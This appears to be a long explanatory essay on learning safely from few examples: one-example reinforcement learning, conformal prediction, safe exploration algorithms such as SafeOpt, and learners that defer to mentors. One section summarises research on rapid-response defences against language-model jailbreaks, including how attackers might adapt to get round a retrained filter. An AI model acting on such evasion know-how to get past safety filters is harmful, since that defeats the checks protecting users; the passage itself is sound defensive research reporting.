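One result seemed to show that a single example could teach a model a lot of mathematics. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on one geometry problem. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score.

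In this kind of training, the model writes many solutions to a problem and a program checks each final answer. The algorithm then compares the solutions and makes the better ones more likely. The model saw only one problem but attempted it 1,024 times in each training step. It solved that problem almost every time before step 100, yet its scores on other problems kept improving for well over a thousand steps, or more than a million attempts. Wrong answers did no harm. The model did learn from one example, but this result is not evidence about problems that allow only one attempt.

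The model also learned less from the training than the scores suggest. Training on another problem, about wind pressure on a sail, worked almost as well as training on the geometry problem. The model could already do most of this problem and was unsure only about the last step, calculating the cube root of 2048. The official answer, 12.8, was slightly wrong, since the cube root is about 12.7.

Wang and colleagues then rewarded the model for any answer in the required format, whether right or wrong, and its score still rose to about 65%. When they instead replaced the official answer with 929725, which the model never produced, the score reached 64.4% because another part of the training encouraged more varied solutions. The untrained model had often failed to finish a solution properly, and almost any training that fixed this helped. Rewarding correct answers to the sail problem added about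 another 7 percentage points, perhaps a fifth of the total gain, which is some evidence of better reasoning.

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared tasks that a model could already do reasonably well with tasks it mostly could not. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on either one selected example or a full set. The scores are percentages.

| Model and test | Before training | One example | Full set |
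|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 65.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen, "Operation" puzzles | 27.2 | 69.2 | 82.4 |
| Qwen, SynLogic puzzles | 1.5 | 0.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 30.3 | 38.6 |
| Llama, SynLogic puzzles | 0.8 | 0.8 | 21.0 |

Training on one example produced most of the full set's gain where the model was already strong, but almost none of it where the model was weak. The full set helped in every row, so the SynLogic puzzles were learnable, but a single puzzle did not contain enough information. If the model never solves its only training problem, every attempt earns the same reward, and the algorithm has no difference in reward to learn from.

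Qwen's results in mathematics may partly come from memorised questions. When given the first 60% of each MATH500 question, it completed 21% of them word for word, which suggests that the test was in its training data. But Wu and colleagues found no sign of memorisation for the Operation puzzles, where one example also worked well, so memorisation cannot be the whole explanation.

In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) extended the experiment to other subjects. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on one elementary algebra problem, and its average score across mathematics, the sciences and other fields rose from 6.4% to 29.2%. Training on a selection of 1,389 mathematics problems instead raised it to only 25.0%. In biology, the single problem raised the score from 5.1% to 51.7%.

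An algebra problem cannot have taught the model biology. Li and colleagues suggest that training strengthened general reasoning, but the model's biology score also rose to 40.3% when they put the same problem and its solution in the prompt, without any training. Most of the biology knowledge was evidently in the model already, and the example helped the model use it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on thousands of problems may work in a similar way. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a base model, Qwen3-4B, with a version trained this way. The base model solved 10.0% of 120 hard competition problems, and the trained version solved 19.3%. They then let the base model write the solutions, but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next words differed. This affected about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the improvement.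 Just making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%.

The base model could not find the useful 4% of choices by itself, and the fixed rules that Zhang and colleagues tried, such as inserting "Wait", did not replace them, so the training was not trivial. But these results support the view that reinforcement learning mostly changes how a model uses abilities it already has, which makes one-example training a poor way for a system that must avoid catastrophe to learn about a new danger. If the model knows nothing about icy bridges, one problem about dry roads will not teach it about them.

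### Declining to answer

A system that has learned from few examples can limit its errors by answering only when it is confident, which is called selective prediction. Suppose a program makes 100 errors on 1,000 photographs, 95 of them among its 300 least confident answers. If it declines to answer those 300, it makes 5 errors in 700 answers, and its error rate falls from 10% to 0.7%.

Declining low-confidence cases works only if a system tends to have lower confidence when it is wrong. The bird program classified an aeroplane as a kestrel with near-total confidence, so no confidence threshold would have prevented the mistake. Someone also has to handle the declined cases, since a patient, for example, still needs a diagnosis.

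Split conformal prediction gives a more precise guarantee. It returns a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) emphasises that the guarantee requires no assumptions about the model and very few about the data. The main one is that new cases come from the same source as the calibration examples.

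To use it in the bird program, the engineers could collect nine new photographs of known species that they have not used for training or as stored examples. For each one, they calculate the squared distance to the stored photograph of the correct species. Suppose the largest of the nine is 6. The program then lists every species whose stored photograph is within a squared distance of 6. For the photograph at (2, 2), it answers "heron or kestrel", because their squared distances are 5 and 2. It lists nothing for the aeroplane, which is a useful warning, although the guarantee does not cover aeroplanes.

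The guarantee holds because, if the next photograph comes from the same source as the other nine, each of the ten is equally likely to have the largest distance. The new photograph's distance therefore exceeds all the others at most 10% of the time, and the correct species is missing from the list only when that happens.

With n calibration examples, the lowest error rate this argument can guarantee is 1/(n + 1). Guaranteeing an error rate of a therefore takes at least 1/a − 1 examples, which is 1 for 50%, 9 for 10%, 999 for 0.1%, and 999,999,999 for one error in a billion. With fewer, the program can meet the guarantee only by listing every possible answer.

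This guarantee is an average over all cases, which is a serious weakness when some cases are much more dangerous than others. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a deadly disease. A program with a 99.9% guarantee could miss the disease in every one of those patients and still meet the guarantee if it was right about everyone else. Doctors would prefer a guarantee for each patient, but *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that this is impossible in general. They could calibrate the program separately for patients with the disease, but they would need 999 of them, and a clinic would have to see about a million patients to find that many.

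### Can one failure prevent the next?

After a failure, engineers want to prevent all similar failures, but one example does not show which failures count as similar. Suppose a delivery robot falls on a wet metal ramp at night. The cause may be the water, the metal, the slope, the darkness or some combination. Banning only that ramp would probably be too narrow, and banning all ramps would make the robot much less useful. Air-crash investigators can learn a lot from a single wreck because physics allows relatively few explanations for a broken part. Engineers know much less about why a neural network fails, so they have to guess how broadly to apply a correction.

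*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measured how well such guesses can work for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce harmful information it was trained to refuse. Developers had tried to build models that resist every jailbreak, but attackers broke even strong defences within hours of release. The paper proposed instead to watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block similar ones.

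One study tested five defences against six known types of attack on three language models. Each defence received as few as one successful example of each attack type. Another language model then wrote up to 1,000 variations on each example, aimed at different harmful requests. The most effective defence used the variations, along with harmless prompts, to retrain a filter that checks each request before the main model answers it. The other defences searched for suspicious text patterns, compared prompts in a feature space, showed the filter similar past attacks, or added protective instructions to the user's prompt.

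With one example per type, the retrained filter cut the success rate of further attacks of the same types by 99.6%, and that of unseen, modified versions by 93.6%. The filter based on text patterns also did well against the original versions, but its effectiveness dropped much more against the modified ones.

The generated variations were essential. When the researchers repeated the original examples instead, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time on average, across original and modified versions. With 1,000 variations per type, this fell to about 1.3%. The model that writes the variations builds in prior assumptions about which features of an attack matter and which are incidental, so the defence is learning from a great deal of earlier knowledge about language as well as from one real failure.

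False alarms matter too, because a filter that blocked everything would stop every attack. All five defences increased refusals of harmless requests, but the retrained filter did so only slightly. The test may somewhat understate that filter's increase, because the harmless prompts used to train it came from the same collection of conversations as those in the test.

A 93.6% reduction is impressive for a single example, but it may not be enough against a persistent attacker. If a modified attack worked half the time before the correction, it would work 3.2% of the time afterward. Assuming attempts succeed independently, someone who tries 100 times would still have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. Even with the 99.6% reduction, the chance would be about 18%.

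Real attackers can also adapt, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that those who know how the defence works may find ways around it. The researchers did not design the modified attacks in the experiment to beat the new filter. These attacks were all versions of types that the defence had already seen, so the experiment did not test whether examples of some types of attack protect against an entirely new type.

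Later work on reasoning gives some reason to doubt that they would. Wu and colleagues trained models on one logic puzzle that the models could sometimes solve. The models improved on other puzzles of the same type but not on different types. An attack filter may generalise differently from a model that solves puzzles, but in both experiments, learning from one example helped most on similar examples.

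Rapid response also depends on the first failure being survivable. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer detects a successful jailbreak only after the model has sent its harmful answer, and they warn that rapid response may be inadequate if a single answer can cause great harm. The method works better when harm requires many exchanges with the model, or when people try a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as making the model repeat a swear word, before they use it for something dangerous. The developer then has time to retrain the filter before anyone does serious damage.

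## Can a learner try only what is already known to be safe?

Rapid response needs a first failure to learn from. If even one failure is unacceptable, a learner can instead start with an action it knows to be safe and use the result to certify similar actions before trying them. Several algorithms do this with a proof of safety, but the proofs differ in their definition of safety and in how much the designers must know beforehand.

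### How a safe set grows

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the best-known of these algorithms. One of its applications is electrical stimulation of the spinal cord after an injury, where some electrode settings help rehabilitation and others cause pain. Each trial of a setting gives a noisy score, and the algorithm must never try a setting whose true score is below a fixed limit. Researchers call this a bandit problem, meaning that each trial adds information but doesn't change the situation the algorithm faces next.

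SafeOpt starts with at least one setting already known to be safe. After each trial, it estimates every setting's score with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that treats the unknown scores as a smooth random curve. The model also gives each estimate a standard deviation, which is small near settings already tried and grows with distance from them. The confidence interval extends a chosen number of standard deviations on either side of the estimate. For example, if the estimate is 1.0 above the limit and the standard deviation is 0.2, an interval of two standard deviations on either side runs from 0.6 to 1.4 above the limit.

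The algorithm then applies the Lipschitz assumption. If the score can change by at most 0.2 per unit of distance, a setting d units away must score at least 0.6 − 0.2 × d above the limit. This stays at or above zero up to d = 3, so SafeOpt adds every setting within 3 units to the safe set. If it later tries the setting 3 units away and gets a lower bound of 0.5 there, it can add settings up to 2.5 units further on. In general, a new setting x′ joins the safe set if some safe setting x satisfies

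(lower bound at x) − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ limit,

where L is the maximum slope.

SafeOpt also needs a rule for choosing which safe setting to try next, because the best settings found so far may be far from the edge of the safe set. A safe setting is a candidate if it could still be the best one, which requires its upper bound to be at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set. It is also a candidate if a score as high as its upper bound would certify another setting as safe. SafeOpt tries the candidate with the widest interval.

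This example uses three settings on a dial that runs from 0 to 20. The maximum slope is 0.2, and the safe set currently ends at 9.5.

| Setting | Interval above the limit | Width | Could be the best | Could expand the safe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.6 | Yes | No, reaches 8.5 at most |
| 4 | 1.1 to 1.5 | 0.4 | Yes | Yes, up to 11.5 |
| 8 | 0.3 to 1.0 | 0.7 | No | Yes, up to 13 |

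SafeOpt tries setting 8, although setting 4 is certain to be better, because the trial may show that settings beyond 9.5 are safe, and some of those may be better still. Sui and colleagues compared this rule with a simpler one that always picks the safe setting with the highest upper bound. On 100 randomly generated functions, the simpler rule did worse on average, because it sometimes skipped poor settings at the edge of the safe range and got stuck.

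If the slope bound and the confidence intervals are valid, SafeOpt guarantees with a probability chosen in advance, say 99%, that every trial in the run is safe. The same 99% also covers the result: after enough trials, the algorithm finds a setting almost as good as the best one it could safely reach. The 1% chance of failure applies to the entire run rather than to each trial, so the risk does not add up as the run gets longer.

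If SafeOpt starts in one of two safe regions separated by an unsafe stretch of the dial, it may never certify any setting in the other region as safe, even if the best setting is there. Noise further shrinks the region it can safely reach, because the algorithm can only learn a score to within some margin of error.

Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt on recorded data from 351 spinal stimulations of injured rats and on a collection of film ratings, with the average rating as the safety limit. An ordinary algorithm without a safety test soon made unsafe choices on both. SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable settings and made unsafe choices "only very rarely". That is a good result for film recommendations, but SafeOpt still made some unsafe choices on real data.

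Robots often must respect several safety limits at once, and these may conflict with performance. A drone's shortest path, for example, may pass too close to an obstacle. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to handle several limits, treating a setting as safe only if it passes the test for every one. The researchers used the method to tune the flight controller of a real four-rotor drone and reported that the tuning was fast and safe. SafeOpt suits this task well because the controller had a known safe setting to start from and only a few numbers to tune.

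### When an action changes what happens next

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 24 metres from a wall, and its brakes can slow it by at most 8 metres per second every second. It needs 25 metres to stop, so it will crash whatever it does, even though it hasn't hit anything yet. A safety test for a moving system therefore has to cover more than the next step.

In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) study the feasible zone, the set of states and actions from which the learner can stay within its limits forever. The more the learner knows, the larger the zone it can rely on. Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 20 metres per second, and its brakes might slow it by anything from 5 to 8 metres per second every second. To be sure of stopping in time, it has to start braking at least 40 metres from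 the wall. If hard braking on an empty road shows that the true figure is at least 7, that distance falls to about 29 metres. The car can then explore a larger zone and collect data there to improve its model further.

Yang and colleagues alternate between these two steps. They prove that the zone never shrinks and the model never gets less accurate, and that the process reaches a point where neither can improve further. On classic control tasks, their algorithm reached this point within a few rounds without breaking a limit. The proof assumes that the current state and action fully determine the next state, so it does not cover random disturbances such as gusts of wind. It also assumes that the initial model, which gives a set of possible next states, always includes the true one. Finally, it assumes that similar actions in similar states have similar results. Yang and colleagues prove that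 an assumption of this kind is necessary, because without it a learner cannot use data from inside the zone to learn anything about the outside.

An earlier method by Berkenkamp and colleagues, which Yang and colleagues summarise, certifies safety with a Lyapunov function. The function gives each state a number, like the height of the ground in a valley, that is lowest at a target state such as a pole balanced upright. If every step lowers the number, a system that starts inside the valley cannot climb out. The method models the unknown dynamics with a Gaussian process and accepts a region only if the number falls even under the worst next state the model allows.

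In a simple case, the system's state is a number x and the target is 0. The model predicts that the system will move from x to 0.6x, with an error of at most 0.1x². This bound grows with distance because the data come from near the target. The new distance from the target is then at most 0.6|x| + 0.1x², which is less than |x| whenever |x| is below 4, so the learner can safely explore that region. If the new data halve the error, the safe region extends to a distance of 8 by the same calculation.

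Lyapunov methods suit tasks with a stable target, such as hovering or balancing. For exploring unknown ground, Moldovan and Abbeel proposed requiring instead that the learner be able to get back. A planetary rover may drive into a smooth crater without breaking any limit on speed or tilt and then find that it cannot climb out. Under this requirement, the rover would enter only if it could probably return. Sui and colleagues describe this problem as more general than the one they study, but they say that a policy satisfying the requirement may not exist, that the algorithms are far more complex, and that nothing guarantees the learner will eventually find a good policy.

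Being able to return is also an imperfect measure of safety. A car that has injured a pedestrian can still drive home, so the designers would have to include the pedestrian's health in the state. But if the state included every lasting change, a surgical robot could never make an incision, because it could not return the patient exactly to their original state, so someone still has to decide which irreversible changes are acceptable.

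### Zero violations on average

Many researchers describe safety with a constrained Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action can cause harm as well as earn reward, and the total harm must stay below a limit. Some algorithms for these problems guarantee zero violations during learning. Liaw and Plaut point out that such guarantees generally depend on having a known safe policy, a bound on the harm in any one step, and a known margin by which the safe policy stays below the limit.

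These conditions let the learner occasionally try an unknown policy while keeping its expected harm within the limit. Suppose the limit is 10 units of expected harm per episode, the safe policy causes 6, and no policy can cause more than 100. If the learner follows an untried policy with probability p and the safe one otherwise, its expected harm is at most 6 + 94p. This stays within the limit for p up to about 4%, so the learner can try a completely unknown policy in one episode out of 25. If the safe policy caused 9 units, the learner could do this in only about one episode out of 91. If the safe policy already reached the limit, or if the possible harm had no upper bound, the learner could never experiment in this way.

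Conservative bandit algorithms apply similar reasoning to a minimum total reward. Suppose a default action earns 1 point per round, and the learner's running total must never fall below 90% of what the default would have earned. If an untried action would earn nothing at worst, the learner can try it in the tenth round after nine rounds of the default, because a total of 9 is 90% of 10. If the untried action could lose 1,000 points, the learner would first have to take the default action for about 10,000 rounds.

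Both examples show that "zero violations" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. If a fatal crash has a cost of 100 and the limit on average cost per episode is 10, a policy that kills someone in one episode out of ten is within the limit. The designers could lower the limit to one crash per million episodes, but then they would need a policy that they already know crashes less often than that. By the rule of three, showing this from experience alone would take more than 3 million episodes without a crash.

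Recent work has extended these guarantees to harder problems without changing their basic form. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner with several goals, such as speed and energy use, and limits on either the whole episode or single steps. Its algorithm uses optimistic estimates of rewards and pessimistic estimates of the limited costs. With high probability, every policy the algorithm runs satisfies the limits, and the gap to the best safe policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T episodes.

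The full guarantee requires the designers to know a policy that is strictly within every limit, and to know its exact expected costs. If they know the policy but not its costs, the learner can estimate the costs cautiously and still avoid violations. If they know neither, the learner has to find a safe policy by trial, and the guarantee is only that the total violation stays below a constant, however long learning continues. That may be acceptable for ordinary costs, but not when the violations are catastrophes. Even when the designers know both, the limit for a single step applies to the expected cost, so an unlucky outcome can still exceed it.

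*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does not assume a fully known model. Its algorithm draws many possible versions of the system's dynamics from a Gaussian process and accepts a policy only if its expected cost is within a tightened limit in every version. If at least one version is close to the true dynamics, the policy is also safe on the real system. The proof assumes smooth dynamics, random noise of a known form, a known bound on how far the true dynamics differ from the initial model, and at least one policy that is safe by some margin under all possible dynamics within that bound.

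The number of versions the proof requires can be enormous. To have a 95% chance that at least one is close enough, the learner needs about

3 × exp(D × (B²/2 + φ))

versions when this number is large, where D is the number of quantities that describe the state and φ measures how rarely a random version stays close to the initial model. With one quantity and B = φ = 1, the exact formula gives 12. With four quantities, B = 2 and φ = 3, it gives about 1.5 billion. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice, and they used the method on real robots as well as in simulation. But a run with fewer versions than the formula requires has experimental support rather than a proof.

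Training a language model may also produce unsafe versions of it along the way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Some methods also make small random changes to the model to find out which changes people prefer, so the people judging see answers from the altered models too. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires all these models to satisfy the limits on harmfulness.

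Their method adds a penalty that grows without bound as the model approaches a limit, and takes smaller training steps when the remaining margin is small or uncertain. It starts from a model known to satisfy every limit with room to spare, and it assumes that the model's behaviour changes smoothly with its weights. In an experiment with a language model, it stayed within the limits throughout training. A standard method got closer to the best possible reward but repeatedly crossed the limits.

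This safety takes a lot of human effort. In the leading term of the bound, halving the acceptable distance from the best policy multiplies the number of human judgments by 256. Since the limits again apply to expected values, a model could satisfy them while occasionally giving an answer that does great damage. The method would therefore suit a limit on average rudeness better than a ban on instructions for making a weapon.

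### Learning when losses have no limit

Liaw and Plaut assume no bound on harm, no known margin and no supervisor. Their learner already has a policy that works well in familiar situations. In each round it sees an input, such as a traffic scene, and either commits to following that policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0 points, while committing earns at most 1 point but can lose any amount.

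In this model, each input is a point in space, and its distance from the origin measures how far out-of-distribution it is. The origin stands for a perfectly familiar input. Committing on an input at the origin earns a positive reward, and the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. Inputs arrive independently from a fixed source. The learner sees a noisy reward when it commits. When it abstains, it does not find out what committing would have earned, so it cannot work out what to do by abstaining alone.

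Standard bandit algorithms begin by trying every action once. Liaw and Plaut show why this can be disastrous. Suppose committing earns 1 − L × distance, and the average distance of the inputs is infinite, which is possible even if every distance is finite. For example, the distance might be 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, so each possibility adds 1 to the average. Abstaining would have earned at least 0, so a learner that always commits in the first round has an expected regret of at least L times the average distance, minus 1, which is infinite.

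The proof also works for a learner that commits with some fixed probability, or that first abstains for a fixed number of rounds. Waiting doesn't help, because the next input is just as likely to be extreme. But the infinite average comes from very rare inputs, and most learners that commit in the first round would lose little. In the example, half of them would face an input at a distance of only 2. The theorem is therefore a warning about systems whose rare failures are large enough to dominate the average, as is usual when a catastrophe is possible.

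Caution also has limits. Suppose the learner will face 1,000 inputs, each at a distance of 1,000 from the origin, and the reward's maximum slope is 1. Committing might earn 1 point every time in one possible world and lose 999 points every time in another. Both worlds are consistent with a good reward at the origin, and the learner cannot tell them apart until it commits.

If a fair coin decides which world the learner is in, a learner that ever commits has a 50% chance of losing 999 points, an average loss of about 500. One that never commits has a 50% chance of missing 1,000 points, also an average loss of 500. If the number of inputs and their distance both grow to T, either loss grows in proportion to T, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. The learner again has to choose between a harmless action and one that may lead to Heaven or Hell.

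Learning is possible between these two extremes. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a trusted region around the origin, with a radius of ln T for a planned T rounds, and always abstains outside it. For a million rounds, the radius is 13.8. If the maximum slope is 1, a trial inside the region can lose only about 13 points, which a learner can tolerate over a million rounds.

The algorithm divides the trusted region into small cubes and keeps an average of the rewards it has received in each one. It commits in a cube until the rewards show with enough confidence that committing there is harmful on average, then abstains there. Unlike SafeOpt, which tries only what the evidence has shown to be safe, this learner tries anything in the trusted region that the evidence has not yet shown to be harmful, so it risks some bad outcomes by design. The radius prevents a catastrophe by limiting how bad those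 outcomes can be.

The region is larger when more rounds are planned, but its size doesn't depend on what the learner finds. Liaw and Plaut suggest that a better algorithm could expand the region around cubes that prove beneficial and use results from one cube to judge its neighbours. Both changes would make the algorithm more like SafeOpt.

The regret is provably sublinear for inputs from any fixed source. The bound has two parts. The first comes from learning inside the region and grows roughly as T to the power (n + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of features that describe an input. The second is the expected number of inputs outside the region, since the learner may miss a point on each.

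Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learning part of the average regret falls to 0.1 points per round after 10ⁿ⁺² rounds, where n is the number of features. Each additional feature therefore multiplies the number of rounds needed by ten.

| Features | Rounds needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1 trillion |
| 100 | 10¹⁰² |

This growth comes from the number of cubes, because the learner has to collect evidence in each one separately. A region 10 cubes wide in each direction contains 10 cubes if there is one feature, 100 if there are two and 10 billion if there are ten. A camera image has thousands of pixels, so the method would need some way to describe each scene with a few relevant numbers. The guarantee would then depend on whether that description captured every dangerous difference.

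Liaw and Plaut ran small simulations with one feature and up to 500,000 rounds. They compared their cautious algorithm with one that always commits, one that always abstains, and a standard bandit algorithm. The cautious algorithm performed well in every case. The standard algorithm did well when committing was always good and when distant inputs were dangerous but very rare, but it failed badly when distant inputs were both dangerous and fairly common. In that last case, about 5% of inputs were outside the trusted region at 500,000 rounds, and the cautious algorithm permanently abstained on them.

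The algorithm must be given the maximum slope and the noise level in advance. The theory covers only losses that are irreparable within a given number of rounds. A loss of 1,000 points ruins a run of 1,000 rounds but hardly matters over a billion. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that an inescapable trap, which no amount of later success could make up for, would need a different model. A death is more like such a trap than like a loss of 1,000 points, and the trusted region would have to exclude every input where a death was possible.

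### Are the bounds valid in practice?

Every guarantee in this section depends on numbers that the designers supply. If the numbers are wrong, the algorithm still runs and reports a safe set. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) examined how people choose these numbers for SafeOpt. As far as they could tell, every existing implementation had replaced the proven confidence intervals with a rule of thumb.

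The reason is easy to see from the original formula. SafeOpt's proof requires an interval of √β standard deviations on either side of the estimate, where

β = 2B + 300 × γ × (ln(t/δ))³.

Here t is the number of trials, δ is the acceptable risk over the whole run, B limits how large and irregular the unknown function can be, and γ measures how much t trials can reveal about it. After 10 trials with a risk of 5%, even B = γ = 1 gives a multiplier of about 211. In the earlier example, with an estimate of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the lower bound would be about 41 below the limit instead of 0.6 above it, so SafeOpt would certify nothing and never leave its starting point.

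Researchers have therefore used fixed multipliers of 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues note that a 2016 study by Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned a quadrotor with a multiplier of 2 and no slope bound, and they accept that such choices have worked well in several applications. But nobody can adjust the multiplier by trial and error when a single failed trial may destroy the robot.

An experiment to test the rule of thumb used 100 random smooth functions, with 10,000 sets of noisy measurements from each. With a multiplier of 2, the true function went outside its confidence interval somewhere in 27% of cases on average. The rate varied enormously between functions, so good results on one problem are weak evidence that the rule will work on another.

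They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function, and 2,862 runs included at least one unsafe trial. The slope bound was correct in this test, since they had calculated the true maximum slope and added 10%, so the confidence intervals were at fault. The test was demanding because the limit was only slightly below the function's average value and much of the range was probably unsafe. The failure rate could be far lower on an easier problem, but the designers of a real system would not know in advance how easy theirs was.

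Fiedler and colleagues propose three repairs. The first, Real-β-SafeOpt, uses newer proofs that give much narrower intervals. The multiplier becomes the bound on the function's irregularity plus a term that the algorithm calculates from the noise and the settings it has tried. This restores the guarantee and is often practical, but it still requires the irregularity bound. That bound was 10 for the functions in their experiment, so a proven multiplier would have been above 10 rather than 2. Researchers can choose the bound in a simulation, but they have almost no way to derive it from what they know about a real robot or patient.

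The second repair, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), tests safety using the maximum slope and a bound on the measurement error, without the Gaussian process. If a trial scores 0.8 above the safety limit and the error is at most 0.2, the true score is at least 0.6 above the limit. With a maximum slope of 0.2, settings up to 3 units away are again safe. The Gaussian process only helps choose among settings that have already passed this test, so a poor model may waste trials but cannot make them unsafe. In simulations on several classes of functions, LoSBO also found better settings than earlier methods.

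The third repair is for machines with too many settings to list. SafeOpt checks every setting on a list, and a machine with ten dials of 100 positions each has 10²⁰ settings. Fiedler and colleagues' other algorithm, LoS-GP-UCB, keeps the slope-based safety test but doesn't need such a list, so it can be used with a moderate number of dials.

Similar objections apply to the newer methods. The proof by Vignola and colleagues needs the same kind of bound on irregularity, applied to the dynamics of a whole system, and the safety of Liaw and Plaut's trusted region depends on the slope they assume.

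LoSBO's main remaining assumption is the maximum slope, and a small error in it can cause harm. If the true maximum were 0.3 instead of 0.2, a setting 3 units away could score 0.3 below the limit even though the algorithm had certified it as safe. The learner cannot safely measure the maximum slope first, because the steepest part of the function may lie among the settings it must not try. Engineers may be able to derive a bound from physics, for example from the greatest force a motor can produce, but they have no comparable way to calculate how sharply a patient's pain could increase between two electrode settings.

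## Can a learner avoid disaster by asking for help?

A doctor may know from experience which electrode settings cause pain, even if nobody can say how sharply the pain increases between them. A learner that can consult the doctor does not have to try the painful settings to find out, but it has to know when to ask. If it asks too rarely, it will eventually make a fatal guess, and asking at every step saves the doctor no work.

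### Admitting ignorance

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) formalized this idea in *Knows What It Knows*. For every input, the learner must either predict the outcome or say "I don't know", in which case it is then shown the outcome. With high probability, all its predictions must be accurate to within a set margin. The number of times it says "I don't know" must stay below a limit fixed in advance.

The simplest algorithm of this kind keeps a list of every rule that fits the outcomes so far. If all the rules on the list give the same prediction for an input, the learner makes that prediction. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", and the outcome then eliminates at least one rule. With 1,000 possible rules, it does this at most 999 times and never makes a mistake.

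A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can learn much faster than one that must never be wrong. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 squares hides a mine. If the learner is allowed to make mistakes, it can predict "no mine" everywhere and be wrong only once, on the square with the mine. If it must never be wrong, it may have to ask about 999 squares, which is worthwhile only if the mine is deadly.

This guarantee fails if the true rule is missing from the list, because the remaining rules may all agree on a wrong answer. The framework also doesn't specify who reveals the outcome. If the learner has to step on a square to find out what is there, admitting ignorance doesn't help, so it needs a mentor.

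### Bayesian learners with a mentor

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) adds a mentor to an MDP that may contain traps. The learner starts with a finite list of possible worlds and a probability for each, and updates these probabilities as it gains experience. When it cannot be confident that an action is safe, it lets the mentor act.

In Plaut and colleagues' (2025) summary of the result, the learner's average regret goes to zero as it gives more weight to the distant future. The mentor must take only safe actions and have some chance of taking the best one. The mentor can otherwise be mediocre, because the learner uses the mentor to learn which actions are safe and works out for itself which of them is best. If a surgeon uses the best technique in only 1 in 100 operations, a learner that watches 300 operations has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

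Kosoy's proof applies only when the number of states is finite, and the regret bound grows in proportion to that number. A learner that describes its situation with 20 yes-or-no features has about a million possible states.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows a much wider range of possible worlds. Its agent collects the most plausible models of the world until their combined probability reaches a chosen level, then looks for the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. Suppose the agent gives 95% probability to a model in which an action earns 1 point and 5% to a model in which it earns nothing, while the mentor reliably earns 0.6. If the chosen level is 90%, the agent considers only the first model and acts, but at 99% it also considers the second and defers to the mentor.

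They proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause an event of a kind that has not happened before, even if the designers never thought of it. The agent also defers to the mentor less and less often, and eventually its prospects are at least as good as the mentor's. However, the guarantee does not rule out the agent repeating a harmful event that has already happened. Plaut and colleagues also point out that such results measure the agent's performance only from wherever it has ended up, which is the forgiving standard under which a learner in Hell counts as a success.

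Both proposals require the true world, or a close approximation, to be among the possibilities the learner considers. The learner also has to recalculate the probability of each one, which is usually impractical in a complex environment.

### Measuring the chance of survival

Plaut and colleagues (2024) proposed a model that does not require a list of possible worlds. At each step, the learner sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor. An action's payoff is the chance that it avoids a catastrophe at that step. The learner tries to maximise the product of its payoffs, which is the measure of survival introduced earlier.

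Regret in this model is the mentor's chance of survival minus the learner's. If the mentor would have a 99% chance of surviving and the learner has a 96% chance, the regret is 3 percentage points. The learner never sees the payoffs, so it can learn only from the mentor's actions.

To use these answers in new situations, the learner relies on an assumption called local generalisation: copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do now. If x is the present input and x′ is an earlier one, then

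|payoff at x of the mentor's action for x − payoff at x of the mentor's action for x′| ≤ L × (distance from x to x′).

Suppose L is 0.1 percentage points per metre, and the mentor once braked for a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. If a pedestrian is now 32 metres ahead, braking adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the risk compared with what the mentor would do now. The assumption doesn't bound the risk of actions the mentor never takes.

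Some assumption of this kind is necessary. Without it, any departure from the mentor's policy might be fatal, and Plaut and colleagues prove that a learner that rarely asks for help cannot always follow that policy.

### Why occasional questions are not enough

Ideally, a learner would become self-sufficient, asking for help on a share of steps that falls to zero as the run gets longer. Plaut and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret of any such learner tends to 1, meaning that in some worlds the mentor is certain to survive and the learner is almost certain not to. This is true even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the learner knows L and all the inputs in advance.

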